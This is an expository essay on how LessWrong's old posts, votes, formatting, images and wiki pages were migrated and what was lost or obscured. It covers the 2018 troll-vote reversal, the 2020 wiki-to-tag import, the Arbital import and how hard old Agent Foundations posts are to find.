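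The team expected to correct the karma totals, because weighted votes had inflated them during the beta. In mid-2018 it introduced strong votes, which let most long-standing users give between 4 and 12 points instead of their usual 2. It also planned to recount old votes as 1, 2 or 3 points each, depending on the voter's *current* karma. Under this rule, a 2010 comment's score would depend partly on karma its voters earned after voting. It is unclear how fully the team carried this out, so the score on an old page may not be the one its first readers saw.

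The team changed some scores for a better reason. LessWrong 1.0 had suffered for years from people who used many accounts to vote others down. marscolony in10years once offered to post comments on behalf of anyone who could not afford the loss of karma, without naming them, and had 169 points "to burn". (Some remarks under that name may therefore be other people's.)

In August 2018, *LW Update 2018-08-10*, which also covered the deleted posts, reported on a search of the old database for spam and troll voters. The team had reversed more than 15,000 votes from more than 500 accounts, roughly as many votes as the whole site had received in March. The developer had looked for patterns in how people created the accounts, and many had used addresses from Mailinator, which provides throwaway inboxes. He suggested that anyone whose old work had been voted down should look at it again.

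The team could separate the trolls' votes from everyone else's only because the old database recorded who had cast each vote. The method relied on one person's judgement, and he described it as mostly "a bunch of heuristics", so he may have missed some trolls and caught a few honest voters. The corrected scores probably better reflect what ordinary readers thought of a comment, but they are less accurate about the score its author saw at the time, which may have been negative and given the author a reason to stop writing.

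## Formatting, images and equations

Damaged formatting can change a post's meaning even when the import has copied every word, whereas a corrected score changes a comment's ranking but not its text.

The database stores a post's source, which is the text and the codes for its headings, links, pictures and formulas. The page readers see can differ from the source, as it does for the old polls and the alignmentforum.org link under Hebbar's post.

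Technical posts can lose the most meaning, because the position of a symbol in a formula is part of what it means. One post from the Agent Foundations Forum contains a proof about logical inductors, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims by letting imaginary traders bet on them. The proof must show that two averages differ by less than ε, a number that can be as small as one likes. It splits the difference into three pieces, none larger than ε/3, and at one step adds two of them to get two-thirds of ε. A program that collects only the characters from the displayed page gets `23ε`, which has every symbol in the right order but is far larger than ε, so the proof no longer works.

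In LaTeX, an author would type that quantity as `\frac{2}{3}\varepsilon`, which marks the fraction explicitly. An import can therefore reproduce the formula from the source but not from the visible text.

One LessWrong 2.0 user complained that the site's font made the numeral 1 look almost identical to a capital I, which can make mathematics easy to misread. A developer agreed but did not want to redraw just one character in a font that otherwise worked well.

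### What each site stored

| Site | How authors wrote posts | How they added formulas |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 1.0 | HTML | Apparently no built-in support |
| Agent Foundations Forum | Pandoc Markdown | LaTeX between dollar signs |
| LessWrong 2.0, early 2018 | Visual editor or plain Markdown | Visual editor only |
| LessWrong 2.0, from August 2018 | Visual editor or plain Markdown | Either editor |

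LessWrong 1.0 stored its posts as HTML, which uses tags to mark formatting such as italics and links. Shortly before the rebuild, a commenter mentioned having built an almost complete LaTeX system for the site with Sam Deere at a hackathon, so the site evidently did not have its own. Authors could type simple formulas in ordinary characters or insert pictures of formulas made elsewhere. It is unclear how many used pictures. Formulas inserted this way can be lost in a move, like any other image.

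The Agent Foundations Forum supported LaTeX by the time it opened to the public. Contributors wrote in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters for formatting, such as asterisks around a word to make it italic. The forum used the Markdown dialect of Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. When a reader asked which HTML tags the forum accepted, someone replied that Pandoc's documentation covered this.

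LessWrong 2.0 gave authors a visual editor and the option to switch to a plain Markdown editor. According to the *Editor Mini-Guide* (2019), a post written in the visual editor would look exactly the same once published. At first only the visual editor accepted formulas, through a keyboard shortcut that some browsers already used for something else. When one user pressed Command-4 to start a formula, the browser switched to its fourth tab instead.

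In August 2018 the team installed a new Markdown processor. *LW Update 2018-08-10* explains that it accepts LaTeX between single dollar signs and follows Pandoc's syntax. Since people also use dollar signs for money, the processor doesn't treat a dollar sign as closing an equation if a digit immediately follows it, so "$4000 and $4000" stays ordinary text. The change came 80 days before the launch of the Alignment Forum, when the team seems to have imported the old forum's posts. Nobody seems to have given the import as the reason for the change, but the new processor could handle roughly the notation used in those posts.

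### Pictures that went missing twice

By June 2009, pictures were missing from some of the posts imported to LessWrong 1.0 from Overcoming Bias. A user reported that the first few pictures in one post were on an outside server and opened when clicked but did not appear in the text. The last one seemed to have been on Overcoming Bias itself and was no longer available. The user later added that work on the problem was apparently under way.

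Whoever did that work probably copied picture files to LessWrong's own server. The evidence is the path of a figure that someone reported missing years later, from the LessWrong 2.0 beta:

`/static/imported/2008/04/10/fig4_2.gif`

The folder name `imported` suggests a copy from the old blog, and the date fits the spring of 2008, when Yudkowsky was publishing his essays on quantum mechanics there. The essays describe light travelling through arrangements of mirrors and make little sense without the diagrams. The user called the sequence "almost completely unreadable".

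The second loss may have occurred because the path does not include a domain name. If a post stores a picture's address this way, the browser fills in the domain of the page it is showing. On the beta, browsers would have requested the files from lesserwrong.com, but the files were only on Trike's server and would not have been copied with the database.

The team apologised and said it was still finishing the image import. A commenter then offered replacements from readthesequences.com, a separate edition of the Sequences. The commenter had redrawn all the diagrams by hand as vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. The licence allowed LessWrong to use them, and anyone could download the whole set in one file. A team member was delighted, but it is unclear whether the team used the new drawings or finished copying the old ones. The new drawings are easier to read, but the originals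 are better for historians because they are what readers saw in 2008.

LessWrong 2.0 created the same risk for newer posts. In mid-2019 authors still could not upload pictures and had to put them on a service such as Dropbox. One reader who followed advice to use Google Drive found that it no longer seemed to allow this. *The new Editor* announced a replacement visual editor that accepted uploads. However, when an author copies a picture from another website and pastes it into a post, LessWrong only links to the picture on that website. People who write in Markdown have to find a host for every picture, and LessWrong's editor guide suggests a free one. If any of these hosts closes or changes its addresses, posts that rely on it will lose their pictures, as the Overcoming Bias posts did.

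### A spot check of four imported posts

Four posts from the Agent Foundations Forum give a rough idea of how well the import handled technical writing. One is the proof about logical inductors. Two are about evidential decision theory, one using robots that may or may not enjoy smoking and the other an agent that plays the stock market. The fourth, *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, uses logical inductors to predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

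Two of the four posts now show code that should be hidden. The decision-theory posts do not, though the one about the stock market is mostly prose and had little that could break.

In the logical-inductor proof, dozens of formulas display as mathematics, including several long chains of inequalities. One does not. The proof introduces an imaginary trader called Vice, and the author put its name in LaTeX to get upright letters:

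| | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | `$\mathrm{Vice} $'s holdings` |
| Intended display | Vice's holdings |
| Actual display | `$\mathrm{Vice} $'s holdings` |

The name displays correctly elsewhere in the proof, but here there is a space before the second dollar sign. Pandoc does not accept a closing dollar sign directly after a space, which is another precaution against mistaking money for mathematics. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong both show the stray code. If the old forum applied Pandoc's rule, its readers saw the same code in 2016, and the import preserved the author's typing error rather than introducing a fault.

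On GreaterWrong, Benson-Tilsen's post opens with the word "author:", the author's name, "title:" and the title again, followed by three dots. This looks like a Pandoc metadata block, which describes the document at the top of the file, isn't part of its text, and can end with three dots. Further down, in a step-by-step algorithm, readers see lines like `<span>input:</span>` and `<span>return </span>`. `<span>` is an HTML tag, normally hidden by browsers, that marks a piece of text, usually so that a site can style it.

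Benson-Tilsen also published the piece as a PDF, so he may have written it in LaTeX and used Pandoc to convert it to Markdown for the forum. Pandoc often leaves such tags when it converts LaTeX. It also parses them when it reads the file again, so the old forum probably hid them. LessWrong's Markdown processor seems to treat them differently. When a user tried to make a subscript with HTML tags in a LessWrong comment, the tags themselves appeared on the page. The most likely cause of the fault is therefore the import, or how the new site displays imported text.

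Both explanations are based on how Pandoc behaves. Saved pages from the old forum would be better evidence, because they would show what its readers saw. Four posts are too few to estimate how common either fault is. Neither fault is very serious, because a specialist can ignore a few tags and can read the algorithm in the PDF if the web page looks doubtful.

The links in these posts may matter more than the tags. Benson-Tilsen takes his notation from a second PDF on GitHub, and much of the post would be hard to follow without it. The logical-inductor proof relies on definitions in another forum post, which it cites by its old address, `agentfoundations.org/item?id=941`. The import did not update that address, so readers who want the definitions depend on the redirect that stopped working for a time.

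A larger check would now be fairly easy. LessWrong offers a Markdown version of most of its pages, intended mainly for AI agents, which anyone can get by adding `?format=markdown` to the address. A short program could download the imported posts in this form and search them for stray tags and unmatched dollar signs. It would not catch everything, because the site may generate the Markdown from another stored format, and that conversion can hide old errors or add new ones.

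### Underscores in pasted links

The most unpopular formatting fault of early 2018 came from the visual editor, not the import. The editor converted Markdown into formatting as people typed. If someone put asterisks around a word and pressed the space bar, the asterisks disappeared and the word changed style. Underscores worked the same way and produced italics.

Web addresses often contain underscores too. When someone pasted one into a comment, the editor could treat a pair of underscores as formatting, remove them and italicize the words between them, which broke the link. This was especially likely with links to the old site, because LessWrong 1.0 separated the words of a title with underscores in its addresses, as in `/lw/deg/less_wrong_product_service_recommendations/`.

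When one user pasted in a complaint about the editor during the vote, the editor converted the asterisks in it and added extra spaces. Another user called the editor "unacceptably broken" but thought the site was otherwise ready to replace the old one. As a workaround, users could type some words, select them and paste the address into a separate box for links. A developer acknowledged that the automatic conversion caused most of the editor's bugs and offered to turn it off if enough people agreed.

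Some users liked the editor. One author pasted in a long essay he had drafted in Google Docs and found that it needed no corrections, which he said was unusual for editors of this kind.

The fault damaged new comments and posts as people wrote them. An import program writes records directly into the database, bypassing the editor, so the underscores in old posts were safe. The editor, as well as the redirects, is therefore a possible cause of a broken link in a LessWrong comment from early 2018.

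### Changing editors

The team has replaced the visual editor twice since then. *The new Editor*, which announced the first replacement, lists "Copy-paste LaTeX without everything breaking!" among the benefits, so copying formulas had evidently been unreliable before. A commenter asked whether authors could export their posts as Markdown, for backups or for use on other sites. A developer answered that they could, and that everything should convert well except LaTeX, which was "a bit janky".

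LessWrong's guide warns that converting a post between the visual editor and Markdown loses information. Footnotes and LaTeX don't reliably survive in either direction, and tables can be converted from Markdown to the visual editor but not back. The guide tells authors to make a backup copy first.

This matters for imported posts because one of the main arguments for migrating was that authors could still correct their work. Suppose a mathematician who prefers the visual editor converts a 2015 Markdown post to fix one symbol in a proof. The conversion may damage other formulas that survived the import, and she might not notice because she would be looking at the line she came to fix. The safest course is to edit the post in its existing format.

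The second replacement came in 2026, when *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced an editor built on Lexical, an open-source text-editing framework. While testing it, the team said the new editor should make it much easier to prevent and investigate shared documents becoming corrupted for no obvious reason. That may help people writing something new, but existing posts and drafts will stay on the previous editor, according to a footnote to the announcement.

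This is probably good for the old technical posts, because they don't have to be converted again. It also means the team has to keep the previous editor working for as long as authors want to correct posts they wrote in it. There is no sign that the team has gone through the imported posts to remove stray code like Benson-Tilsen's tags, so those repairs still depend on someone noticing the fault, either an author or a reader who can contact one.

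## Importing the old wiki

A reader who finds stray code in a post can ask its author to fix it, but a wiki page usually has no single author to ask, because dozens of people may have edited it over the years.

### Why a wiki page is harder to move

The old site's introduction to itself is a good example. LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]* includes John Maxwell's March 2012 complaint from the page's discussion area. He had been editing the page to make the community look less like a cult, but another editor, Grognor, kept reverting his changes. Maxwell wanted to find a version they could both accept. Copying only the current text that month would have preserved the version of whichever editor had changed it last.

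An import has to bring the revision history as well as the text, because the history shows who wrote what and includes the versions that were later replaced. The history for LessWrong's copy of the About page has 47 entries, with editors' names and dates from 2014. One editor appears under a username followed by a full name in brackets, which looks like a LessWrong display name rather than a wiki login. If so, the import matched at least some wiki editors to their accounts on the main site, even though the wiki at first used separate logins.

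Other pages never had a final text. LessWrong's *Article summaries* was a working list that volunteers used to track which posts already had a summary. Many posts have two summaries, one under the other, and "Blue or Green on Regulation?" has three. The volunteers compiled the list from separate pages for each year. MediaWiki can combine pages automatically by storing an instruction to fetch another page's text. A program that copies the source of such a page may get the instruction without the text, much as the 2018 import got the old polls' tags without the polls.

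Links also work differently on a wiki. A link in a blog post contains a full web address, but MediaWiki editors normally link to another page by typing its title, and one page can have several titles. On the old wiki, for example, "Adversarial system" leads to "Adversarial process". An import has to match each title to the right page, and a link to a page that nobody imported has no destination.

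Permission can also be a problem, because no single author can give it for a whole wiki. When developers at Debian (2025), a free operating system, planned to replace their wiki, the licence of the old content was unclear. One developer argued against waiting until this was settled, but he also opposed starting with an empty site and letting individuals copy pages over, because people would probably ignore the licence and leave the new wiki's licensing even less clear. He preferred to make one coordinated switch and handle the licence separately. There is no sign that licensing delayed the LessWrong import.

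### Why the wiki waited until 2020

The team does not seem to have explained why it left the wiki out of the March 2018 changeover. The wiki had its own software and address, so the team could leave it out without breaking anything. The wiki was also quiet. An old version of the community's history on LessWrong describes it in 2016 as having "low traction" and possibly needing to be cut back to whatever people still used.

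The most likely reason is that LessWrong 2.0 had nowhere to put the pages. It had no wiki and did not yet have a full system of tags, the subject labels that readers attach to posts. *Wiki/Tagging*, LessWrong's list of posts about these features, shows that the team asked for interviews about tagging, search and wikis in November 2019, tried out a larger set of tags in April 2020, and opened tag creation to users in July. Each tag had a page that described a concept and listed posts about it, much like a page on the old wiki, so two months later the team started moving the wiki into the tag system.

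The old wiki was still getting about two thousand page views a day. As with LessWrong 1.0 in 2018, visitors who arrived through an old link saw little of the current discussion, which was on a different site. The team wanted these visitors to find the rest of LessWrong, and expected users of the active site to keep the imported pages up to date. The pages would also appear in LessWrong's search results, and readers could comment on them, subscribe to them, and preview them by hovering over a link.

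### Sorting 600 pages

Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, went through about 600 pages and recorded a decision about each in a spreadsheet. The team announced the import, which covered 573 pages and 266,000 words, on 12 September 2020.

| Type of import | Pages | Can people use it to label posts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag page | 76 | Yes | Scope Insensitivity |
| Merged into an existing tag | 111 | Yes | Groupthink |
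| Wiki-only page | 386 | No | Absent-Minded Driver |
| Total | 573 | | |

These are the figures in Ruby's list of imported pages, and they add up to the total in the announcement. However, the list names only 75 tags under its heading for 76 new tags. The missing one may have been on the blank line between "Ontological Crisis" and "Personal Identity". According to the list's history on LessWrong, an editor later added a warning that people had since deleted or merged some pages. An editor also added that the import was complete, but left in an older sentence saying that the merges were still under way. No one has edited the list since June 2021, so it shows what the team imported rather than what exists now.

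Two-thirds of the pages became wiki-only. Ruby gives three possible reasons: the concept was not notable enough, it overlapped with another one, or the page was not about a concept at all. Overlapping tags are less useful because a person labelling a post has to choose between them or apply them all. So "Simulation Hypothesis" is a tag and "Simulation Argument" is a wiki-only page.

Some of the choices look odd. "Timeless Decision Theory" and "Ambient Decision Theory" became tags, but "Updateless Decision Theory" went on the wiki-only list, even though contributors to the Agent Foundations Forum had written about it from the forum's first weeks. An administrator can fix a mistake of this kind by ticking a box to change the page's type, and Ruby invited readers to point such cases out.

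The selection was generous. Ruby's stated aim was to preserve anything of substance, even if it fitted badly, so that the team could eventually turn off the old wiki. The list includes a chat log from April 2009, ideas for a Melbourne meetup, and two pages called "Lesswrong:Aboutpage" and "Lesswrongcopy:Aboutpage". It also includes titles such as "I Don'T Know" and "Yudkowsky's 84Th Law", probably because a program capitalized every word and treated the letters after an apostrophe or a number as new words.

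### How a merge worked

The 111 pages that matched an existing tag needed more work than the others, because each concept now had two texts. A merge took two steps:

1. A program copied the old page's revision history and placed it before the tag's own history. The visible text stayed the same.
2. A person read both texts and combined them into one, choosing the better version where they conflicted.

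Until somebody did the second step, readers saw only the tag's description, which was sometimes a line or two. The old text was on the site, but readers had to click "History" to find it.

When someone imports old revisions of a page that already exists, MediaWiki usually changes the visible text only if the newest imported revision is more recent than the newest one already there, according to Wikipedia's account of its own early records. This is a sensible default because it prevents older work from overwriting current work, but it means that an import can be complete while readers see nothing new.

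The history of LessWrong's *Dark Arts* page, which is about manipulative persuasion, shows both steps. At least 24 revisions came from the old wiki, and their numbers begin with 0.0. The numbering then jumps to 1.1.0, where the site's counter shows 411 characters added and 3,053 removed. These figures probably come from comparing the last text from the old wiki with a description written separately for the tag, not from an editor deleting most of the page. Several small edits follow, one of which left the note "FIXME: This definition is wrong" in the text. Revision 1.7.0 added 2,931 characters and restored most of the old text.

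Not all of the old text came back. The old page opened by defining the dark arts as rhetorical techniques that exploit cognitive biases, and said they were usually found in sales, politics and religion. The current LessWrong version has a broader definition, which includes self-deception, and omits the sentence about where the techniques are usually found. Such changes are normal when two texts are combined, and anyone can still read the old opening in the page history.

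### The complaint about missing passages

While the merges were under way, a commenter noticed that the more detailed parts of some old pages had disappeared. For example, "Dark Arts" had lost a passage on persuasion technology, which argues that PowerPoint slides make it harder for an audience to object. "Groupthink" had lost one on how the word "community", applied to people who only meet online, gives them a false sense of needing to stick together. The commenter thought this material was worth keeping but out of place in a label's description, and suggested moving it to new wiki-only pages.

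The team disagreed about where the old wiki content belonged. One person replied that tag pages were supposed to be wiki pages, however long. The site would show the beginning of a long page and put the rest behind a "Read More" button, so people who only wanted to know what a tag meant would not have to scroll through an essay. The same person attributed most of the missing content to unfinished merges, but admitted that the history made the disappearance look deliberate.

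Both passages came back. The one about virtual communities is on LessWrong's "Groupthink" page, which Ruby last edited on 1 October 2020, less than three weeks after the announcement. The one about persuasion technology is in "Dark Arts".

The last edit to "Dark Arts" on LessWrong was in November 2021, so the merge was finished by then, and probably a year earlier. The commenter described the pages accurately, but the loss was temporary.

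Keeping everything on one page was probably better. If the discussion of groupthink were split between a tag page and a wiki-only page, editors would tend to maintain the one with more visitors.

### The page that Ruby missed

The same commenter also found pages that the team had not imported, and named "Adversarial process" as an important one. Ruby saw no reason for leaving it out, found no decision beside it in the spreadsheet, and said the team could import it. Another reply called some of the other leftover pages "pretty random and low-quality". The team expected to leave most of them out, but people would still be able to read them and could ask for particular ones to be added.

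*Adversarial process*, a short article on LessWrong's old wiki that the team did not import, is about settling questions by having each side argue its own case. It covers courts and elections, then suggests that prediction markets and Wikipedia work similarly, since opposing bids or edits push towards a balance. The loss is minor, but the article is as substantial as many of the pages the team imported.

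The promised import does not seem to have happened. The page is on none of Ruby's three lists, and GreaterWrong's 2026 list of tags, which may leave out wiki-only pages, has nothing between "Adversarial Examples" and "Adversarial Training". The closest page on the current LessWrong site is *Adversarial Collaboration (Dispute Protocol)*, which describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's method for getting two researchers who disagree to design an experiment together. It contains none of the old article's text.

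In the Debian discussion, one developer suggested a way to avoid this kind of mistake, which was to import everything into a separate area of the new wiki instead of selecting pages by hand. People could then move pages to their proper places when they needed them, and MediaWiki would leave a redirect at each old title. LessWrong's wiki-only type could have served as that separate area. If the program had imported every page as wiki-only by default, a page with a blank cell in the spreadsheet would have been put in the wrong category instead of being left out. The site would have gained a few dozen more poor pages, but it had already accepted two copies of the old About page.

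### The clean-up

The program could not do everything, so the team asked for volunteers. The team had spent the summer recruiting people to tag posts, and in August it had announced that the tagging was 100% complete. It opened those volunteers' chat group to anyone who wanted to help with the wiki.

Besides merging, the volunteers had to fix links and other elements that had imported badly, update outdated pages, and find posts for the new tags. They also had to rewrite many opening paragraphs, because the preview showed readers the first paragraph. The opening of an imported page may therefore be its newest part, so it is worth checking the page's history before quoting it as the view of the old wiki's editors.

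Old wiki pages often ended with a list of recommended posts, and one volunteer asked whether to delete these lists, since every tag page now listed its posts automatically. The answer was to keep a list if its posts introduced the term or explained it especially well. An automatic list doesn't single out such posts, because it includes every post that anyone has labelled.

At first the volunteers tracked their work in Ruby's spreadsheet. On 23 September the team replaced it with flags on the pages, such as one for pages that still needed merging, and a dashboard that listed the pages with each flag. An editor who finished one page could go directly to the next. The editing screen linked to the original page on the old site and to the latest imported revision. The team advised people to copy from the imported revision, where the program had already corrected the links.

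When the dashboard opened, 75 merges were left, so volunteers and staff had apparently dealt with about a third of the 111 in eleven days. On 24 November 2020, *Latest and Greatest Wiki Tag Updates* announced that the import was complete after dozens of hours of clean-up. It also named the combined system "Wiki-Tag". The team had liked "twiki", but it did worse in a poll, and a commenter had pointed out that a wiki program called TWiki already existed.

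Not every page was good after the merges, so the team kept the flags for long-term maintenance and let any user set or remove them.

### The old site

The originals are still online at old-wiki.lesswrong.com, despite the plan to turn the site off. The latest evidence is a February 2026 copy of an index page that lists the posts of early 2009 in order, with each post's author and the concepts it introduced or discussed. Ruby's list includes the summaries of the 2009 posts but not this index, so the old site may have the only working copy.

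The team's promise to keep the remaining pages accessible therefore depends on a server that it once meant to shut down. Before shutting it down, the team would have to import those pages or make a static archive of them. An archive would be easy to make, since nobody needs to edit the old wiki any more.

In 2020, a commenter asked whether the team would redirect each old wiki page to its new version, or at least add a link to the new one. A reply addressed each of the commenter's other questions but not this one. A reader who reaches an old page directly may not realise that a newer version exists.

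### Wiki pages that anyone can create

For more than four years after the import, ordinary users could edit wiki-only pages but could not create them. In *Proposal* (2024), an exchange with Gwern about combining forums and wikis, Habryka said the team had never really let people make personal wiki pages, mainly because readers would have nowhere to find them. He thought the right time to change this might be when the team imported Arbital, another site that was slowly deteriorating.

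Arbital's founders intended it as a successor to Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. By early 2025 nobody could log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes how the team worked with MIRI to move its public pages that February. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there, nearly as much as the whole imported wiki. Most of the pages explained ideas and would have made poor labels for posts, so the team decided to let users create wiki-only pages too.

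The team redesigned its wiki pages for the move, and some of the changes deal with problems from 2020. Editors can now write a separate summary for the preview, so the first paragraph no longer has to serve as both preview and introduction. A page can also have several "lenses", or tabs that treat the same subject differently. Someone who thinks a page is poor can add a lens and leave the existing text alone, which would have let Maxwell and Grognor each have a tab on the old About page in 2012. Readers' likes determine the order of the tabs.

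Gwern doubted that a wiki with many versions of each page would attract enough writers. He knew of none that had really succeeded, because there is usually too little editing to sustain many versions and people soon abandon their own. He also thought few people enjoy writing an anonymous summary that everyone can agree on. He suggested keeping one shared entry on each subject and showing individual users' entries below it, which is fairly close to what the team built.

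The change also lets users add the missing pages themselves instead of waiting for the team. Copying "Adversarial process" from the old site would take a few minutes, but there is no sign that anyone has done it.

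## Finding the old material today

Anyone who has the address of "Adversarial process" can still read it on the old wiki. Someone who searches the current LessWrong for pages about courts or debate will probably miss it, because the page was never part of that site. It helps to separate three things:

- An item is *preserved* if its record still exists.
- It is *reachable* if an address leads to it.
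- It is *discoverable* if someone who does not know the address can find it.

In early 2018 the comments under deleted posts were preserved but not reachable. "Adversarial process" is preserved and reachable but hard to discover.

The first two tests have yes-or-no answers, but the third depends on what the searcher already knows. An exact title is enough to find almost anything, but a searcher who knows only that somebody worked on a certain problem around 2017 needs a label, a list or a link from another post.

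### One post from the old forum

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes two ways an agent that relies on a logical inductor can make bad decisions. In the first, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10. One of the inductor's imaginary traders has most of the money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10. This bet leads the agent to keep taking the 5, which cancels the bet each time, so the trader never loses and nobody finds out that the bet was wrong.

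Garrabrant wrote this for the Agent Foundations Forum. In September 2025 its page on LessWrong showed the following:

| | |
|---|---|
| LessWrong score | 37 |
| Alignment Forum score | 24 |
| Comments | 5, of which 4 date from 2017 |
| Labels | Logical Induction, Personal Blog |
| Agent Foundations label | No |

The post is still available on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, but it may be hard to find. Readers who know the term "logical induction" can find it under that label, but someone looking for what the old forum produced would more naturally open LessWrong's tag page for the field, *Agent Foundations*, which does not list the post.

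In September 2026 the tag covered more than 200 posts, but none from the forum's first three years. The oldest was from April 2018. "Why Agentic AI is the New Standard for Customer Service" is also under the tag, though it is unrelated to the forum's work.

Tags came to LessWrong after the forum's posts did, and people apply them by hand. Someone gave Garrabrant's post only the narrower tag, perhaps because it seemed sufficient or because the broader one did not exist yet. Any reader with an account could add the broader tag now, but the post would start far down that tag's page. The page lists the "Most Relevant" posts first, apparently according to how many users have agreed that the tag fits. In February 2026 the top post had 18 points for relevance and the fifteenth had 3.

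### What a low score means

A score of 37 points is good for a post of this kind. GreaterWrong's copy of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the posts that link to it, with their scores as of 2024. Six technical posts on related problems, written between May 2017 and April 2018, had between 0 and 9 points. "Density Zero Exploration" had 4 and "Predictable Exploration" had 0. Some later posts on the list had more than 100.

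A score of 0 on an imported post may not reflect what its first readers thought of it. They read it at agentfoundations.org, and it is unclear whether the import brought over any of the Likes they gave. If it didn't, the score counts only votes from people who found the post later on LessWrong.

The comments under Garrabrant's post show the same effect. The four from 2017 discuss whether the first obstacle is a real problem or comes from the way he set it up, and they have 7 points in total. Daniel Kokotajlo added the fifth about six years later, when more people were probably around to vote, and it has 20 points.

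The change of site only partly explains the low scores, since mathematical posts tend to get few votes anywhere. Still, a score near zero is weak evidence about an imported post's quality. A strongly negative score would be stronger evidence, because people must have read the post and disliked it. Low scores also tend to persist, because few people read a low-ranked post and so few can correct its ranking, much as Garrabrant's agent never finds out about the 10.

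Comparing the two scores suggests that most of the 37 points on Garrabrant's post come from Alignment Forum members. By contrast, "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation" had 84 points on the AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page in March 2025 and 315 on LessWrong in February 2026. Garrabrant's post evidently still has mainly specialist readers, so its LessWrong score is a poor measure of how they regard it.

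### Search, dates and sequences

Anyone who remembers a phrase from an old post can try the site search. Issa Rice's *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* mentions that LessWrong's search ran on a separate service, Algolia. A service like this searches its own copy of the text, so an import has to update that copy as well as the database. Otherwise, a post can have a working address but be missing from the search results. There is no sign that this happened to the old forum's posts.

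Sorting by date is fairest to unpopular posts because scores don't affect the order. In GreaterWrong's date archive, a post with −12 points from 24 February 2026 appears directly above one with 179. Imported posts kept their original dates, so someone who knows that a discussion took place in April 2017 can look through that month's posts. The archive is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the year.

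A sequence is a set of posts that an editor has already chosen and put in order. Yudkowsky's essays are easy to find mainly because they are organized this way, and they later became a book, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong. Anyone can make a sequence from less famous posts. Rob Bensinger, for example, assembled *Naturalized Induction* (2020), a sequence on how a reasoner can treat itself as part of the world it reasons about.

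*Welcome, new contributors!*, the notice that opened the old forum to outside contributions, said that several of the forum's contributors would soon write summary posts with links to the existing work on each topic. Any such summaries are probably a better guide to the early posts than the tag page, though their links may depend on the forum's old addresses.

Readers can also find older posts through links in newer ones. For example, the full-text version of "Embedded Agency", near the top of the Agent Foundations tag page, links to Garrabrant's post.

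### The 1,000-item limit

Comments have no titles or subject labels, so an author's profile is often the best way to find one. In March 2018 a user noticed that GreaterWrong's profiles didn't list every comment for anyone with more than 1,000. The missing comments were still in their threads, but readers couldn't reach them by paging back through the profile. The user assumed that the new LessWrong had the same limit, and pointed out that the old site showed everything.

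Habryka did not want LessWrong's server to return more than 1,000 comments per request, because of the load. That limit is reasonable, since a program can normally request a long list one page at a time. But GreaterWrong's profiles showed posts and comments in a single list, and LessWrong's interface could not supply the two sorted together by date, so GreaterWrong requested the whole history at once and sorted it itself.

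Its developer explained that the separate tabs for posts and comments worked at any length. The user opened them by adding `show=posts` or `show=comments` to the profile's address and found nothing missing, but called this workaround "definitely non-obvious" and suggested a notice on the combined page.

The user also suggested a way to fix the combined list. Suppose someone has written 200 posts and 5,000 comments, and a reader wants to skip the newest 3,000 items:

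1. Those 3,000 items must be some number of posts plus enough comments to make up the total. The program guesses 100 posts and 2,900 comments.
2. It requests the dates of the 100th post and the 2,900th comment.
3. If the post is much older than the comment, the guess included too many posts, so the program tries 50. If the post is much newer, it tries 150.
4. It keeps halving the range until the two dates are close together, then requests the next few items of each kind.

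This takes about eight guesses instead of a download of 5,200 items.

The 1,000-comment limit affected few people, but they had written a large part of the archive. A May 2026 crawl of the site contains 13,141 comments by the user wedrifid, so a list of 1,000 would show less than 8% of them. Even a complete profile covers only one account, so a reader looking for Hanson's comments from 2008 also has to know about his Robin_Hanson2 account.

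### The lost sidebar

LessWrong 2.0 left out the old site's sidebar of upcoming meetups, and organisers who had gained newcomers through it complained during the week of the vote. One commenter told the team that organisers' concerns should be among its top three priorities.

A team member replied that most websites surround an article with links and notifications, each of which makes the reader decide whether to keep reading. The team tried to give each page of LessWrong 2.0 a single focus, and a sidebar works against that. The team planned to feature meetups on the front page, but the same person admitted this would not help someone who followed a link to a single essay.

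One user proposed estimating each reader's location from their IP address and showing any nearby meetup between the post and the comments. Someone else objected that suggestions there would resemble the lists under clickbait articles. This person preferred links that authors had chosen, as on Wikipedia, but was also happy with a permanent sidebar.

The organisers had the better evidence, because newcomers had told them how they found the meetups. Meetup notices do take up readers' attention, but that effect is harder to measure. The readers affected visit the site often enough to complain, whereas someone who never saw a notice doesn't know what they missed.

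Old posts have the same problem, because a page devoted to one essay gives readers few ways to find others. The team has since relaxed its rule. By September 2025, the page for Garrabrant's post linked to his other posts, to posts that mention it, and to the week's popular posts. The links to popular posts send readers towards new writing. LessWrong's guide for AI agents describes how to request meetup events near a given latitude and longitude, but this helps only people who already want to find a meetup.

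### One post at several addresses

Garrabrant's post has an address on each of the three current sites, as well as its old one at agentfoundations.org. If LessWrong is down, a reader can try GreaterWrong. But a search engine that finds the same text in several places usually shows only one of them, and the choice affects which score and comments the reader sees.

When a program reduces GreaterWrong's version of the post to plain text, the formulas can disappear, leaving "Let is a logical inductor" as the first definition. The LessWrong version keeps the symbols but runs them together. A search engine or AI model that uses the GreaterWrong text without the formulas will have the argument but not its mathematics.

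The main risk in counting citations is that a program may count one post as several works. The three current addresses share an identifier, so they are easy to match, but the old forum's address contains only an item number. LessWrong's software seems to match at least some of the old addresses. GreaterWrong's list of links to the post has 36 entries, several of them from 2017, when the post had only its old address. But the list also contains duplicates, such as MIRI's 2017 fundraising appeal, which appears twice from LessWrong and once from the EA Forum.

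The safest citation gives the author, title, date and original forum, along with one current link. If the link breaks, a reader can still search for the title. Naming the forum also makes clear that the post was not first published on LessWrong.

### Searching by meaning

Ordinary search can miss old technical writing because the vocabulary changes. "Naturalized induction" and "embedded agency" name overlapping problems, and someone who knows only the newer term may not search for the older one.

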